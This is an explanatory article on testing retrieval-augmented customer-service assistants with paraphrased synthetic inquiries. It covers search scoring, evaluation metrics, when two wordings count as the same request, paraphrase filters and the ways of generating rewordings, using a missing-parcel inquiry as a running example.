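# Testing retrieval-augmented customer assistants with paraphrased synthetic inquiries

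## What a retrieval-augmented assistant does and how it is tested

A retrieval-augmented assistant searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and has a language model write an answer from them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which used Wikipedia as the collection. A company's customer assistant uses the company's own help articles and policies instead, and staff can correct an article without retraining the model.

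The company needs to estimate how often the assistant will answer correctly, both before launch and after every change. One way is to have a language model reword real customer inquiries many times each, then run the assistant on the reworded versions. The accuracy of the estimate depends partly on how the assistant responds to wording.

### One inquiry from message to answer

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "My parcel says delivered but I never got it." The customer needs to know what to do about an order that hasn't arrived, although the tracking page shows it as delivered. That need is the *request*, and the customer's sentence is one *wording* of it. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) make a similar distinction in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, where they treat a query as a representation, "not necessarily very good or very complete", of what a user needs.

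The shop is imaginary, but its help article follows a real one, Amazon's *Find a Missing Package that Shows as Delivered*. The customer should check the shipping address on the order, look around the delivery spot, ask household members and neighbours, and wait 48 hours, because carriers sometimes scan a package as delivered before it arrives. If the package is still missing after that, the customer should contact customer service. The correct answer includes all of these steps, and the correct action is to give that answer. Promising a refund or transferring the customer to a human agent straight away would be wrong.

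Some assistants begin by rewriting the customer's message as a search query. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service assistant in which a language model writes the query from the latest message and the earlier conversation. Rewriting can remove typos and chatter, but it can also remove details the search needs. If the model shortens the parcel inquiry to "parcel not received", the query omits the fact that tracking shows a delivery, and an article about late orders becomes the better match.

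Next comes the search. The older method matches words, and its best-known formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza derive in full. Each query word that also occurs in an article adds this much to the article's score:

$$\frac{tf}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf}\;\times\;\log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

*tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the article, *dl* is the article's length, *avdl* is the average length, *N* is the number of articles in the collection, and *n* is the number that contain the word. The settings are *k*₁ and *b*. The left-hand factor grows with repetition but never reaches 1, so repeating a word can raise an article's score only so far. The right-hand factor gives rare words more weight. A word that is missing from the article adds nothing to the score, even if the article contains a word with a similar meaning.

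Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on the parcel inquiry. The shop has 500 articles of about equal length, *k*₁ is 0.9, and the shop's writers prefer "package" to "parcel". "Delivered" occurs in 60 articles and three times in the right one, which adds 1.53 points to that article's score (using natural logarithms). "Parcel" occurs in only four articles. The right one isn't among them, but an article about dropping off returns at a parcel shop uses the word twice. That article scores 3.24 points for "parcel" alone and outranks the right article, assuming that none of the customer's other words counts for much. If the customer had written "package", which occurs in 150 articles and six times in the right one, the right article would have scored 2.26 and the parcel-shop article nothing. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) also point out in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*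 that even a slight typo can throw off a method that requires exact matches.

Search by meaning avoids this problem by using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a trained model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which each list has 768 numbers. One model converts all the passages in advance, and another converts the question when it arrives. The search then returns the passages whose lists have the largest dot product with the question's list, calculated by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. In the paper's example, embedding search can match the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to a passage about "the villain Sauron", even though "bad guy" and "villain" have no word in common. It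 should also have little trouble matching "parcel" with "package" for the same reason.

Embedding search can also confuse inquiries that share most of their meaning. An inquiry about a package that tracking shows as delivered is close to one about a package that is merely late, so a rewording that plays down the tracking status may lead the search to the wrong article. Embedding search is also weak at matching exact strings, such as product names and version numbers. *RAGSmith* (2025) recommends combining it with BM25 for support tickets and chat transcripts, because BM25 picks up those strings and embeddings handle complaints that customers phrase in their own way.

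*Hybrid search* runs both searches and merges the results. According to *PILLAR* (2026), the main search engines offer it as a standard feature, though many simple assistants still use embeddings alone. Merging needs a rule because the two kinds of score are on different scales. One rule rescales both and takes a weighted average. Another, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the positions. Each article gets 1/(*k* + rank) from each search, and the system adds the two. *ShopEase* (Tiwari and Kumar, 2026), a customer-support system, sets *k* to 60. Suppose that word search puts the parcel-shop article first and the right article eighth, while embedding search puts the right article first and the parcel-shop article twelfth. The right article gets 1/68 + 1/61 = 0.0311 and the parcel-shop article gets 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303, so the right article ranks slightly higher. If a different wording of the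 inquiry moved the right article from first to fifth in the embedding search, its score would drop to 0.0301 and it would rank below the parcel-shop article.

The system then keeps the top few passages and discards the rest. Before this cutoff, Wu and colleagues add a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. If an assistant passes five passages to the language model, a rewording that moves the right article from second to fifth place leaves it available to the model, but a smaller shift from fifth to sixth removes it.

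Finally, the language model reads the customer's message and the selected passages and writes the answer. Even when the right article is among those passages, the customer's wording can lead to a wrong answer. A customer who writes "I never got it, so when do I get my money back?" assumes a refund is due, and the model may accept that assumption and leave out the 48-hour wait. The model may also answer from the wrong one of its five passages, or misread the right one. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page with the actual rule, which required customers to claim before travelling. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia and won.

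### From an inquiry to a test score

The parcel inquiry needs a *label*, a record of what counts as correct, before it can be used as a test item. The label can name a source (the article on packages that show as delivered), an answer (the steps, with the 48-hour wait) or an action (give the answer). Each catches errors that the others miss. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the source label was the identifier of a single help-centre entry, and some items also had an action label (answer, ask for clarification or hand over to a human). Tiwari and Kumar used a much coarser label, one of six categories such as Refund, Return or Shipping. With such a label, an assistant that found an article on shipping fees would be marked correct on the parcel inquiry.

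Action labels are the most sensitive to small additions. If the customer adds "and that was three days ago", the 48 hours have passed and the correct action becomes a transfer to customer service. The advice for senders in Royal Mail's *An item is shown as delivered but my customer hasn’t received it?* also depends on when the item was scanned.

With labels in place, the scores are simple arithmetic. Here is an invented test of five questions.

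| Question | Rank of the correct article | In the top five? | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My parcel says delivered but I never got it | 2 | yes | yes |
| How do I send back shoes that don't fit? | 1 and 8 (two articles) | yes | yes |
| Can I still change the address on today's order? | 4 | yes | no |
| Why did you charge my card twice? | 5 | yes | no |
| Do you ship to Norway? | 9 | no | yes |

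*Hit@k* is the share of questions with a correct source among the top *k* results. Four of the five questions have one in the top five, so Hit@5 is 80%. *Answer accuracy*, the share of questions that the assistant answered correctly, is three out of five, or 60%. The two measures differ on three questions. For the address change, the model based its answer on a higher-ranked article about the address saved in a customer's account. For Norway, it answered correctly without the labelled article, perhaps because another passage mentioned Norway or because it guessed.

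*Recall@k* is the share of a question's relevant sources that appear in the top *k*. It differs from Hit@k only when a question has more than one relevant source. The shoes question has two, an article on the returns policy and another on how to print the label. Only the first is in the top five, so the question scores 1 on Hit@5 and 0.5 on Recall@5. The average Recall@5 over the five questions is 70%.

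Published figures under these names are not always comparable. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) uses Hit@5 in the sense given here. Karpukhin and colleagues count any passage that contains the answer as a hit, even if nobody labelled it as the source. Wu and colleagues also apply Hit@1 to the language model's final choice of help-centre entry, so there it measures the whole assistant up to that point, not just search.

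Measuring answer accuracy also requires a person or a model to judge whether a free-text answer is correct. One approach that Alaofi and colleagues discuss is to break the ideal answer into small facts, called *nuggets*, and check for each one. The parcel answer might have four: check the address, look and ask around, wait 48 hours, then contact customer service. The shop still has to decide whether three out of four is enough to pass, though an answer that omits the 48-hour wait probably should not pass.

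### Three kinds of synthetic question

*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test set as many real user questions with answers from experts. Few teams have one, so teams have a language model write questions instead. The results vary a good deal depending on what material the model was given.

A *seeded paraphrase* is a model's rewording of a real inquiry, called the *seed*. Given the parcel inquiry, the model might write "Tracking has my package down as dropped off, but there's nothing here." The paraphrase keeps the seed's label if the request is still the same.

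A *document-derived question* is one written by a model that has seen the passage containing the answer. Filice and colleagues describe the usual procedure: pick documents from the collection, have a model write questions that each document can answer, along with the answers, and filter out the bad ones. Given the shop's article, the model might write "How long should I wait after a package shows as delivered before I contact customer service?" The question needs no separate source labeling because the model wrote it from a known document. But it assumes a waiting period, which a customer with a missing parcel has no reason to suspect.

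A model writes a *need-derived question* from only a description of the user's situation, such as "The order page shows a package as delivered yesterday; the customer has looked for it and cannot find it." The model is not given a customer's words or the article's, and somebody has to work out the label separately. Researchers in information retrieval have long built test sets the same way, by giving people a statement of a need and collecting the queries they write.

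Filice and colleagues mention a mixed approach, in which the model is given real user queries as examples of style while it writes questions about a document. These questions are still document-derived, because the model's input includes the answer.

Teams most commonly use synthetic questions because an assistant has no customer logs before launch. This reason applies to document-derived and need-derived questions. A team using seeded paraphrases, however, already has some real inquiries, perhaps from email or an older chatbot, and uses the model to get more wordings from this small supply. Cost is a second reason. Kucia and Gawlik note that synthetic questions give teams large test sets cheaply, whereas real questions have to come from customers and then need labels.

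Privacy is another reason to use synthetic inquiries. Customer messages contain names, addresses and order numbers, and *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation* (2025) proposes synthetic test sets partly to avoid exposing such data. A paraphrase can still copy an order number from its seed message, so a team that wants the privacy benefit has to remove personal details first. Teams also use synthetic inquiries to cover rare requests. For example, a shop may hear once a year from a customer whose parcel went to a neighbour who has since moved away, and a model can paraphrase that message twenty times. This gives the shop twenty wordings of one rare request but doesn't cover rare requests that are missing from the seed file.

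### Validity and repeatability

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 90% of its synthetic questions correctly. The test has *absolute validity* if the assistant would also answer 90% of real customers' inquiries correctly. It has *ranking validity* if it ranks competing assistants in the same order as real inquiries would. A test can have either without the other. If assistants A and B score 90% and 84% on the test but 70% and 64% with customers, the test overstates both scores by 20 points but still ranks the better assistant first. If they score 80% and 79% on the test but 79% and 80% with customers, each test score is off by only one point, but the test ranks the wrong assistant first.

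Alaofi and colleagues suggest checking simulated test data for both kinds of validity: whether searches with generated queries work about as well as searches with human ones, and whether generated relevance labels rank systems in the same order as human labels. Which kind matters depends on the decision. A team choosing between two embedding models can use inflated scores as long as they rank the models correctly, but a manager deciding whether the assistant is good enough to go live, or how many human agents to keep on, needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

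*Repeatability* is a separate matter of whether the score comes out the same when the team reruns the test or uses a new batch of questions made in the same way. Some variation is normal, because a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A larger test set usually makes the score steadier, but a steady score can still be inaccurate. Suppose the generator writes 2,000 paraphrases that always use "package", as the help articles do. The assistant might score 93% on them every week while customers who write "parcel" keep getting directions to the parcel shop, and another 2,000 paraphrases from the same generator would not reveal the problem.

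## When two wordings count as the same request

A seeded paraphrase takes its label from the seed, so it is a fair test item only if that label is still correct. This suggests treating two wordings as *equivalent* in testing if the same label is correct for both. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rewording affects retrieval-augmented systems, uses almost the same rule. It counts a rewritten question as consistent with the original if a human annotator would give both the same correct answer. *What is a Question?* defines a question more abstractly, as the set of assertions that answer it, and treats two questions as equivalent if the same assertions answer both.

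Whether two wordings are equivalent depends on which label the test scores. Adding "and that was three days ago" to the parcel inquiry changes the correct action but not the correct help article, so the two versions are equivalent in a test that checks only search, but not in one that checks actions. A team that scores both has to check each paraphrase against both labels.

### Other ways to define sameness

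Some other criteria are easier to apply. Two inquiries might count as the same if they share a topic, an intent category (a broad class such as Shipping or Return) or a help page. A stricter criterion is *entailment* in both directions, which is how *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) describes paraphrasing. One text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is true.

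The table applies these criteria to five invented pairs. In these examples, the month is June, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days and passes angry customers to a human agent.

| First wording | Second wording | Same topic | Same intent category | Same help page | Entailment both ways | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want to cancel my order | I want to send my order back | yes | no | no | no | no |
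| My parcel says delivered but I never got it | My parcel is two days late | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Can I return the boots I bought last week? | Can I return the boots I bought in March? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| My parcel says delivered but I never got it | My sister's birthday parcel says delivered but I never got it | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| My parcel says delivered but I never got it | MY PARCEL SAYS DELIVERED BUT I NEVER GOT IT!!! | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

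Matching requests by topic, category or help page is too loose. The two boots questions share a help page, but its policy allows one return and not the other. Two-way entailment, which requires each message to imply the other, can wrongly separate or match messages. It separates the birthday parcel messages because the first implies nothing about a sister, even though the advice is the same. It also counts the message in capitals as the same request because the facts are identical, even though this shop would handle it differently.

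Many inquiries are questions, which are neither true nor false, so entailment needs a different definition for them. *Question answering* describes one from formal semantics, in which one question entails another if a full answer to the first also answers the second. For example, "Who is going to the party?" entails "Is John going to the party?" Likewise, "What is your returns policy?" entails "Can I return boots I've worn once?" but not the other way round. A paraphrase that widens the question about boots into the one about the policy changes the answer from a yes or no to a whole policy.

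People also use the word "paraphrase" more loosely than the two-way rule allows. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that annotators found entailment in both directions in only 64% of the pairs they had labelled as paraphrases, in one direction in 28%, and in neither in 8%. These pairs weren't customer inquiries, so the percentages may not carry over, but a team that requires two-way entailment will probably reject many rewordings that most people would accept.

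### Small changes that alter the label

A shop may treat "cancel" and "return" differently, even though they are close in everyday speech. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark built on simulated customer-service conversations, has a retail policy that lets the assistant cancel pending orders and return delivered ones. Under that policy, a paraphrase that changes "I want to cancel my order" to "I want to return my order" is invalid. But if the customer wrote "I want to cancel the boots that came yesterday", only a return is possible, so a paraphrase with "return" keeps the label. That paraphrase is valid, but it makes the item easier by removing the difficulty that made the seed worth testing, which is that "cancel" might have led the search to the wrong article.

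Dates often decide eligibility. If a customer asks in June, "Can I return the boots I bought on 3 March?", the answer is no. Without the date, the assistant should state the 30-day rule or ask when the boots arrived. Cao and colleagues required annotators to reject any rewrite that changed a constraint of time or place. Even an unchanged seed can go out of date. On 20 March, the answer to the boots question would have been yes, so the shop should store the date of each inquiry and give it to the assistant during the test.

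A paraphrase that drops a negation can reverse the correct answer. "I haven't opened the box, can I send it back?" and "I've opened the box, can I send it back?" need opposite replies from a shop that accepts only unopened goods. The wording of the two messages is nearly identical, and some automatic checks miss the difference.

A vague paraphrase may call for a question instead of an answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer who has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one, so the support agent asks a person to clear up the ambiguity before it acts. If a seed reads "Please cancel the boots, keep the coat" and the paraphrase reads "Please cancel my order", the correct action changes from cancelling the boots to asking which order the customer means. The vague version is still a useful test item because customers write vague messages,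 but it needs a new label.

Anger is harder to handle because companies have different rules about it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on an AI agent on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace, which covered 680,676 chats. Monitoring software passed a chat to a human worker if it detected a high risk of failure, and one trigger was a customer expressing frustration or dissatisfaction. Under such a rule, the correct action for an angry rewording differs from that for the calm seed, even if the facts are identical. Under the *τ-bench* policy, the correct action stays the same, because the assistant may transfer a customer only if it cannot handle the request itself.

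Two benchmarks of simulated customers follow the second approach. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) varies the customer's emotion while keeping the task and its success conditions fixed, and *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with personality and communication style. A test builder can choose either approach but first needs to know the company's handover rule. On Taobao, human workers kept up service quality when they took over technical problems but were less effective with customers who were already frustrated, so those results don't show that a handover is always best for the customer.

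A distressed message may also contain new facts. If a paraphrase adds that the missing parcel holds a child's medicine, telling the customer to wait 48 hours is probably wrong, whatever the tone.

### Automatic checks and the paraphrases they remove

The simplest check is the *cosine similarity* between the embeddings of the seed and the paraphrase, which is their dot product after scaling both embeddings to length 1. Identical texts score 1. The team then keeps every paraphrase that scores above a chosen threshold. Cao and colleagues used 0.7 with an embedding model called MPNet.

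Sentences with opposite meanings can pass an embedding similarity check. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a version of MPNet to compare "Global warming is real" with "Global warming is a hoax" and got a similarity of 0.81. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used another embedding model to compare two long sentences that differed only in the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Better training can reduce the problem. After Truong and colleagues trained MPNet on negated sentences, the score for the global-warming pair fell to 0.39. But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test of whether they place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

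Raising the threshold makes the check stricter, but it also removes variety. In *ParaCotta* (2022), a collection of synthetic paraphrases, people judged rewordings that stayed close to the original's words to be more similar in meaning than more varied ones. Suppose, with invented scores, that "Your site reckons it's here. It isn't." has a similarity of 0.68 to the parcel seed, and "My parcel says delivered and I got it" has a similarity of 0.92. Only the first is a good paraphrase, because the second says the parcel arrived, but any threshold that keeps the first also keeps the second. A threshold of 0.95 would reject both, but the paraphrases it kept would mostly be near copies, such as the seed with "package" in place of "parcel", which barely test how the assistant handles unfamiliar wording.

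Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, add a filter against paraphrases that are too close to the original wording. They had a model reword factual and mathematical benchmark questions, then discarded any version whose word overlap with the original was 0.8 or more, measured against the shorter of the two texts. They also ran an entailment model in both directions between the original and the paraphrase, and kept the paraphrase only if both scores exceeded 0.75. The two-way check is good at catching omissions. A message about boots bought on 3 March implies that the customer bought boots, but a message that only mentions buying boots doesn't imply the date, so a version without the date should fail.

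A third filter in the same study is a language model that judges, yes or no, whether two questions ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions and have the same answer. A single judge agreed with human annotators on 92.4% of pairs from a set of school maths problems. When Faghih and colleagues required a second judge to agree, the match rose to about 97.7%. The number of surviving paraphrases depended heavily on the second judge. The average per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

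The stricter filters made little difference to the study's conclusions. For LLaMA-3 8B, the usual result across the paraphrases differed from the result on the original wording for 13.7% of the maths problems with one judge, and for 12.6% or 13.1% with two. The choice of filter may matter more for customer inquiries, because a valid rewording of a maths problem has to keep its numbers, while a customer can describe a missing parcel without using any of the seed's words. Faghih and colleagues regard their filtered paraphrases as a conservative lower bound on the variety of real wording.

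In a later study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged paraphrases with different models from the one that wrote them. People agreed with the whole set of filters on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. The judge's instructions also matter. Both studies told the judge to reject any change of sentiment, and neither asked the paraphrasing model for an angry tone. A shop that copied this method would lose angry versions of calm messages even where its policy treats them the same. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a test closer to the same-label definition, which is whether the rewording changes or removes information so that the original answer no longer holds. Its model judge agreed with human annotators 94% of the time.

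*EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the answer more directly. A model rewrote each question about a collection of company emails, answered the new version and judged whether that answer matched the original answer. If not, it tried again up to 15 times. Only 265 of 528,569 questions were left without an accepted rewording. The questions were derived from documents, but the method would also suit real inquiries. However, the same model did all three jobs, so if it failed to detect a missing condition when rewriting a question, it might fail again when answering.

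Model filters can also reject many good questions. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark of document-derived questions in finance, law and patents, researchers rechecked the decisions of two such filters. Each filter had rejected 120 of the sampled items, and the researchers found nothing wrong with 51 of one filter's rejects and 59 of the other's. Of the 240 items that the filters had accepted, 20 were bad. *RARE* justifies this balance on the ground that a flawed question does more harm than losing a good one. That is reasonable if the wrongly rejected items are typical of the rest. If they are mostly oddly worded, however, losing them makes the test easier, so a shop should have a person read a sample of the rejects before deleting them.

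### Round-trip consistency

Another filter, *round-trip consistency*, runs each synthetic question through a search system and keeps the question only if its source document ranks near the top of the results. Search will probably fail to find the source document for a vague or irrelevant question, in which case the filter removes the question. *Promptagator* (2022) applied this filter to questions generated from documents, which served as training data for a search model.

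That can be a sensible way to choose training material. *S³-R1* (2026) uses a related filter for a model that learns to search with BM25. It compares an answer from the source document with an answer from BM25's top results and drops the question if the two differ too much, because a question is useless for that training if BM25 can't find what is needed to answer it. Even for training, the benefit of filtering may be shrinking. *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) found that unfiltered questions from one newer model worked about as well as *Promptagator*'s filtered ones.

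In a test set, the same filter removes the questions on which search fails, but the test should measure those failures. For the parcel inquiry in the previous section, word search ranked the article about parcel shops above the right one. A filter that kept only questions whose right article ranked first would delete the customer's wording and keep a version with "package".

Suppose the shop has 100 valid paraphrases and the assistant's search puts the right article in the top five for 80 of them. If the shop filters the paraphrases with the same search and cutoff, it keeps only those 80, and Hit@5 rises from 80% to 100% even though the assistant hasn't improved. Filtering with a different search system would distort the result less. If that system also kept 80 paraphrases, and the assistant found the right article for 74 of those and for 6 of the 20 rejects, the measured Hit@5 would be 92.5%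 instead of 80%.

A validity check can work without search. *It's All Relative!* (2023) uses a language model to judge whether the source passage is relevant to the question. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) gives a model the question and the correct documents, and rejects the question if the model can't recover the answer. Either check would keep a hard but valid wording of the parcel inquiry. For seeded paraphrases, relevance alone isn't enough, because the returns page is relevant to the boots question with or without its date. The model's answer also has to match the seed's label.

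### How many invalid paraphrases remain

The automatic checks all need some comparison with human judgment. After applying the 0.7 threshold, Cao and colleagues had two researchers annotate 250 rewrites by hand and reported that 94.67% kept the original answer. This figure seems to cover only the 150 rewrites from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, because it equals their average. The rates for the other 100, from a set of simple factual questions, average about 97%, so the share over all 250 would be between 95% and 96%.

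The rates also varied by type of rewriting. Among the Natural Questions rewrites, all of the more polite versions kept the answer, compared with 90% of the less formal ones and 86.7% of those with added typos. The annotators rejected a rewrite with typos if more than two characters had changed in a name. That rule would be too lenient for order numbers, where one wrong digit points to another customer's order.

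In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates for some kinds of rewording. GPT-4 rewrote search queries in the style of various users, and crowdworkers compared 611 of the rewrites with the originals. A pair counted as having the same meaning only if two annotators independently said it did. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who missed a planted pair that shared words but differed in meaning. The meaning stayed the same in 97% of queries in the style of voice search, 76% of plain paraphrases, 72% of queries in an expert's style and 67% of those in a child's. One rewrite turned "how much money do I need in Bangkok" into a question about a reporter's budget for a work trip.

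Each of these percentages rests on fewer than 40 pairs. Unlike the study by Cao and colleagues, this one had no similarity filter, and its annotators judged meaning instead of the answer. Both studies reworded existing questions, as a shop would, but search queries usually have fewer conditions than customer inquiries, so a shop can't safely assume either rate for its own paraphrases. It would need to check a sample, with annotators who can see the label and the policy behind it. An annotator who doesn't know that only unopened goods can be returned may not notice that the paraphrase left out the unopened box.

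Invalid paraphrases lower the score of a good assistant. Suppose a test has 1,000 paraphrases and 947 are valid, in line with the figure from Cao and colleagues. The assistant answers 95% of the valid ones correctly, or about 900. It also responds sensibly to the other 53, but the grader marks those responses wrong because the labels no longer match the requests. The assistant scores 90%, five points below its accuracy on the valid paraphrases, and even a perfect assistant would score only 94.7%. If only 76% of the paraphrases were valid, the same assistant would score 72%.

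In general, if *v* is the share of valid paraphrases, *a* the assistant's accuracy on them and *m* the share of invalid ones that the grader marks correct, then

$$\text{score} = v\,a + (1-v)\,m$$

The example sets *m* to zero, but a careless assistant can have a high *m*. Suppose a second assistant answers only 94% of the valid paraphrases correctly, which earns it 890 points. It tends to overlook dates and negations, so it gives the seed's answer to 40 of the 53 invalid paraphrases, and the grader marks all 40 correct. It scores 93% and beats the better assistant by three points. A shop that knows only *v* therefore can't correct the scores. It has to find the invalid paraphrases and remove or relabel them, or measure *m* separately for each assistant.

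## How synthetic paraphrases are made

How a team makes its paraphrases largely determines how many are invalid and what mistakes those contain. A script that adds typing errors rarely changes the request, but a model told to write as somebody else may add facts. Each method can also produce only certain kinds of wording.

### A taxonomy of rewordings

Web search researchers identified the main kinds of rewording before language models became the usual tool. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, started from queries that crowdworkers wrote after reading a short description of a situation, such as wondering what a Raspberry Pi computer costs. Each description produced 57.7 different queries on average. The researchers sorted 100 pairs of queries into types, then labelled another 550 pairs, some with more than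 one type.

| Type | Example pair | Share of labels | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "cures for a bald spot" / "cures for baldness" | 33% | yes |
| Broader or narrower | "american civil war" / "number of battles in south carolina during civil war" | 26% | no |
| Naturality (question or keywords) | "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" / "zinc wilson's disease" | 18% | yes |
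| Change of aspect | "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" / "signs of spider bite" | 17% | no |
| Word order | "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" / "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" | 6% | yes |
| Misspelling | "raspberry pi" / "raspeberry pi" | not counted | yes |

The percentages don't include misspellings because a spellchecker had already corrected the queries. They may not hold for a shop's customer messages, since annotators agreed only moderately on the types and web queries are shorter than most customer messages.

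In 43% of cases, though, two people in the same situation had asked for different things. Penha and colleagues built generators only for the types of variation that keep the meaning, and seeded paraphrases also keep the meaning of the original inquiry. Paraphrases of the parcel inquiry will therefore not include the question of whether the shop refunds stolen parcels.

Hagen, Scells and Potthast later used these types to repeat the experiments on newer search models (*Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*), and Alaofi and colleagues later used four of them in their study of user profiles.

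### Typing errors, synonyms and round-trip translation

The simplest generator is a script that adds spelling errors to the seed. Cao and colleagues gave each word a 20% chance of an added, deleted or substituted character. At that rate, the nine-word parcel inquiry would get 1.8 errors on average and come out unchanged 13% of the time (0.8⁹), but the researchers required at least one edit. A per-word rate suits short questions better than long messages, because a 40-word complaint would get about eight errors, probably more than most customers make.

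Penha and colleagues put one error in each query. Their scripts swapped two neighbouring characters or replaced one character with either a random one or one from a nearby key. They skipped common words such as "the", so every error fell on a word likely to matter to the search. Real typing errors are less harmful on average, because some fall on words such as "but", where they barely affect the search.

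Scripts can also replace words with synonyms, but they handle context badly. One of the Penha generators took the first synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Only 37% of its outputs were valid on one set of queries and 36% on the other.

*Round-trip translation* uses a model to translate the seed into another language and back, which slightly changes the wording and grammar. When Penha and colleagues used German, only 53% and 47% of the results were valid, partly because some queries came back unchanged. Cao and colleagues used Afrikaans and found that 95% to 97% of the rewrites kept the original answer, but they had discarded unchanged versions and filtered for similarity before checking.

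Translation often damages names. In the examples from Cao and colleagues, "HMS Blankney" came back as "HMS Blankey" and "Michael Jack" as "Michael Jacques". It can also lose part of the question, as when a query about how many pieces are in a Terry's chocolate orange became "How many pieces of Terry's Chocolate Orange". A shop could reduce the problem by replacing product names and order numbers with placeholders before translation and restoring them afterwards.

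### Rewriting along one dimension

Researchers can prompt a language model to change one property of a question's wording and keep everything else the same. Cao and colleagues took 5,000 questions from each of four question sets and had GPT-4o-mini make them less formal, less readable or more polite. They used three prompts for each property, which gave 15,000 rewrites per property for each question set. They then used automatic measures to check whether the property had changed enough. For example, a formality classifier had to give a less formal rewrite under a 50% probability of being formal, and a politeness classifier had to give a more polite rewrite a combined probability of at least 50% across the polite classes.

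For readability they used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier texts:

$$206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The parcel inquiry has nine words and 13 syllables and scores 75.5. A rewrite had to score below 60. "Notwithstanding a recorded delivery status, my parcel remains unreceived" also has nine words, but its 22 syllables lower its score to −9. Hardly any customer would write this sentence, but it passes easily because the threshold only confirms that the text is hard to read.

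Models also repeat stock phrases. The prompts for informal rewrites warned against repeating "hey, so like", and one banned "Yo" as an opener. The published rewrites still include "Hey, so like, do you know what genre Golden is?" and "Yo, do you know who wrote Intensity?" Many of the polite rewrites begin "Would you be so kind as to share".

These phrases add length as well as tone. On average, the informal rewrites were about 14 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the originals, and the polite ones about seven. Any fall in search quality on the informal questions could therefore come partly from the extra words, and an informal customer might just as easily write less. A team that wants to measure the effect of tone alone should keep the length roughly constant and check the rewrites, because a length instruction in the prompt isn't enough. The readability prompts specified a length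 within 10% of the original, but the rewrites were still five tokens longer on average.

Changing the customer's circumstances is riskier than changing tone. *PQR* (2026), which presents a method for generating questions that make a shopping assistant fail, includes a rewrite of "how many amps and good on hardwood?" for someone redecorating a room. The new version asks about cleaning hardwood floors "during a room redecoration", which the original customer never mentioned. The addition is harmless in a question about a vacuum cleaner, but an added circumstance can change the answer to a question about returns. A rewrite for tone can also change what is being asked. In another example, an assertive version replaced "How can I check?", which referred to the vacuum's weight, with "where can I find it?"

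### Rewriting as a described user

A prompt can describe the person who is writing instead of naming a property. Alaofi and colleagues tested this on 129 web search queries from a public search competition, 53 from 2021 and 76 from 2022. They wrote 18 profiles of three kinds. Six were *personas* with a background and search habits, such as Emily the scientist, Anne the retired nurse and Noah the curious child. Eight described a group by a single trait: child, senior, native speaker, non-native speaker, novice, expert, mobile user or voice user. The other four were rewording types from the Penha taxonomy.

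The researchers prompted GPT-4 with the seed query and the profile, and asked for three queries that kept the seed's meaning and that such a user would be likely to write. This produced 6,966 variants. They also ran the prompt without a profile to get 387 neutral variants, which let them separate the effect of the profile from the model's ordinary rewording.

They first checked that the wording had changed, using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of words a variant shares with its seed divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" and "Treatment for nausea from antibiotics" share two of ten words, so their index is 0.2. The index averaged 0.32 across all profiles. Every profile except the non-native speaker produced significantly less overlap than the neutral prompt.

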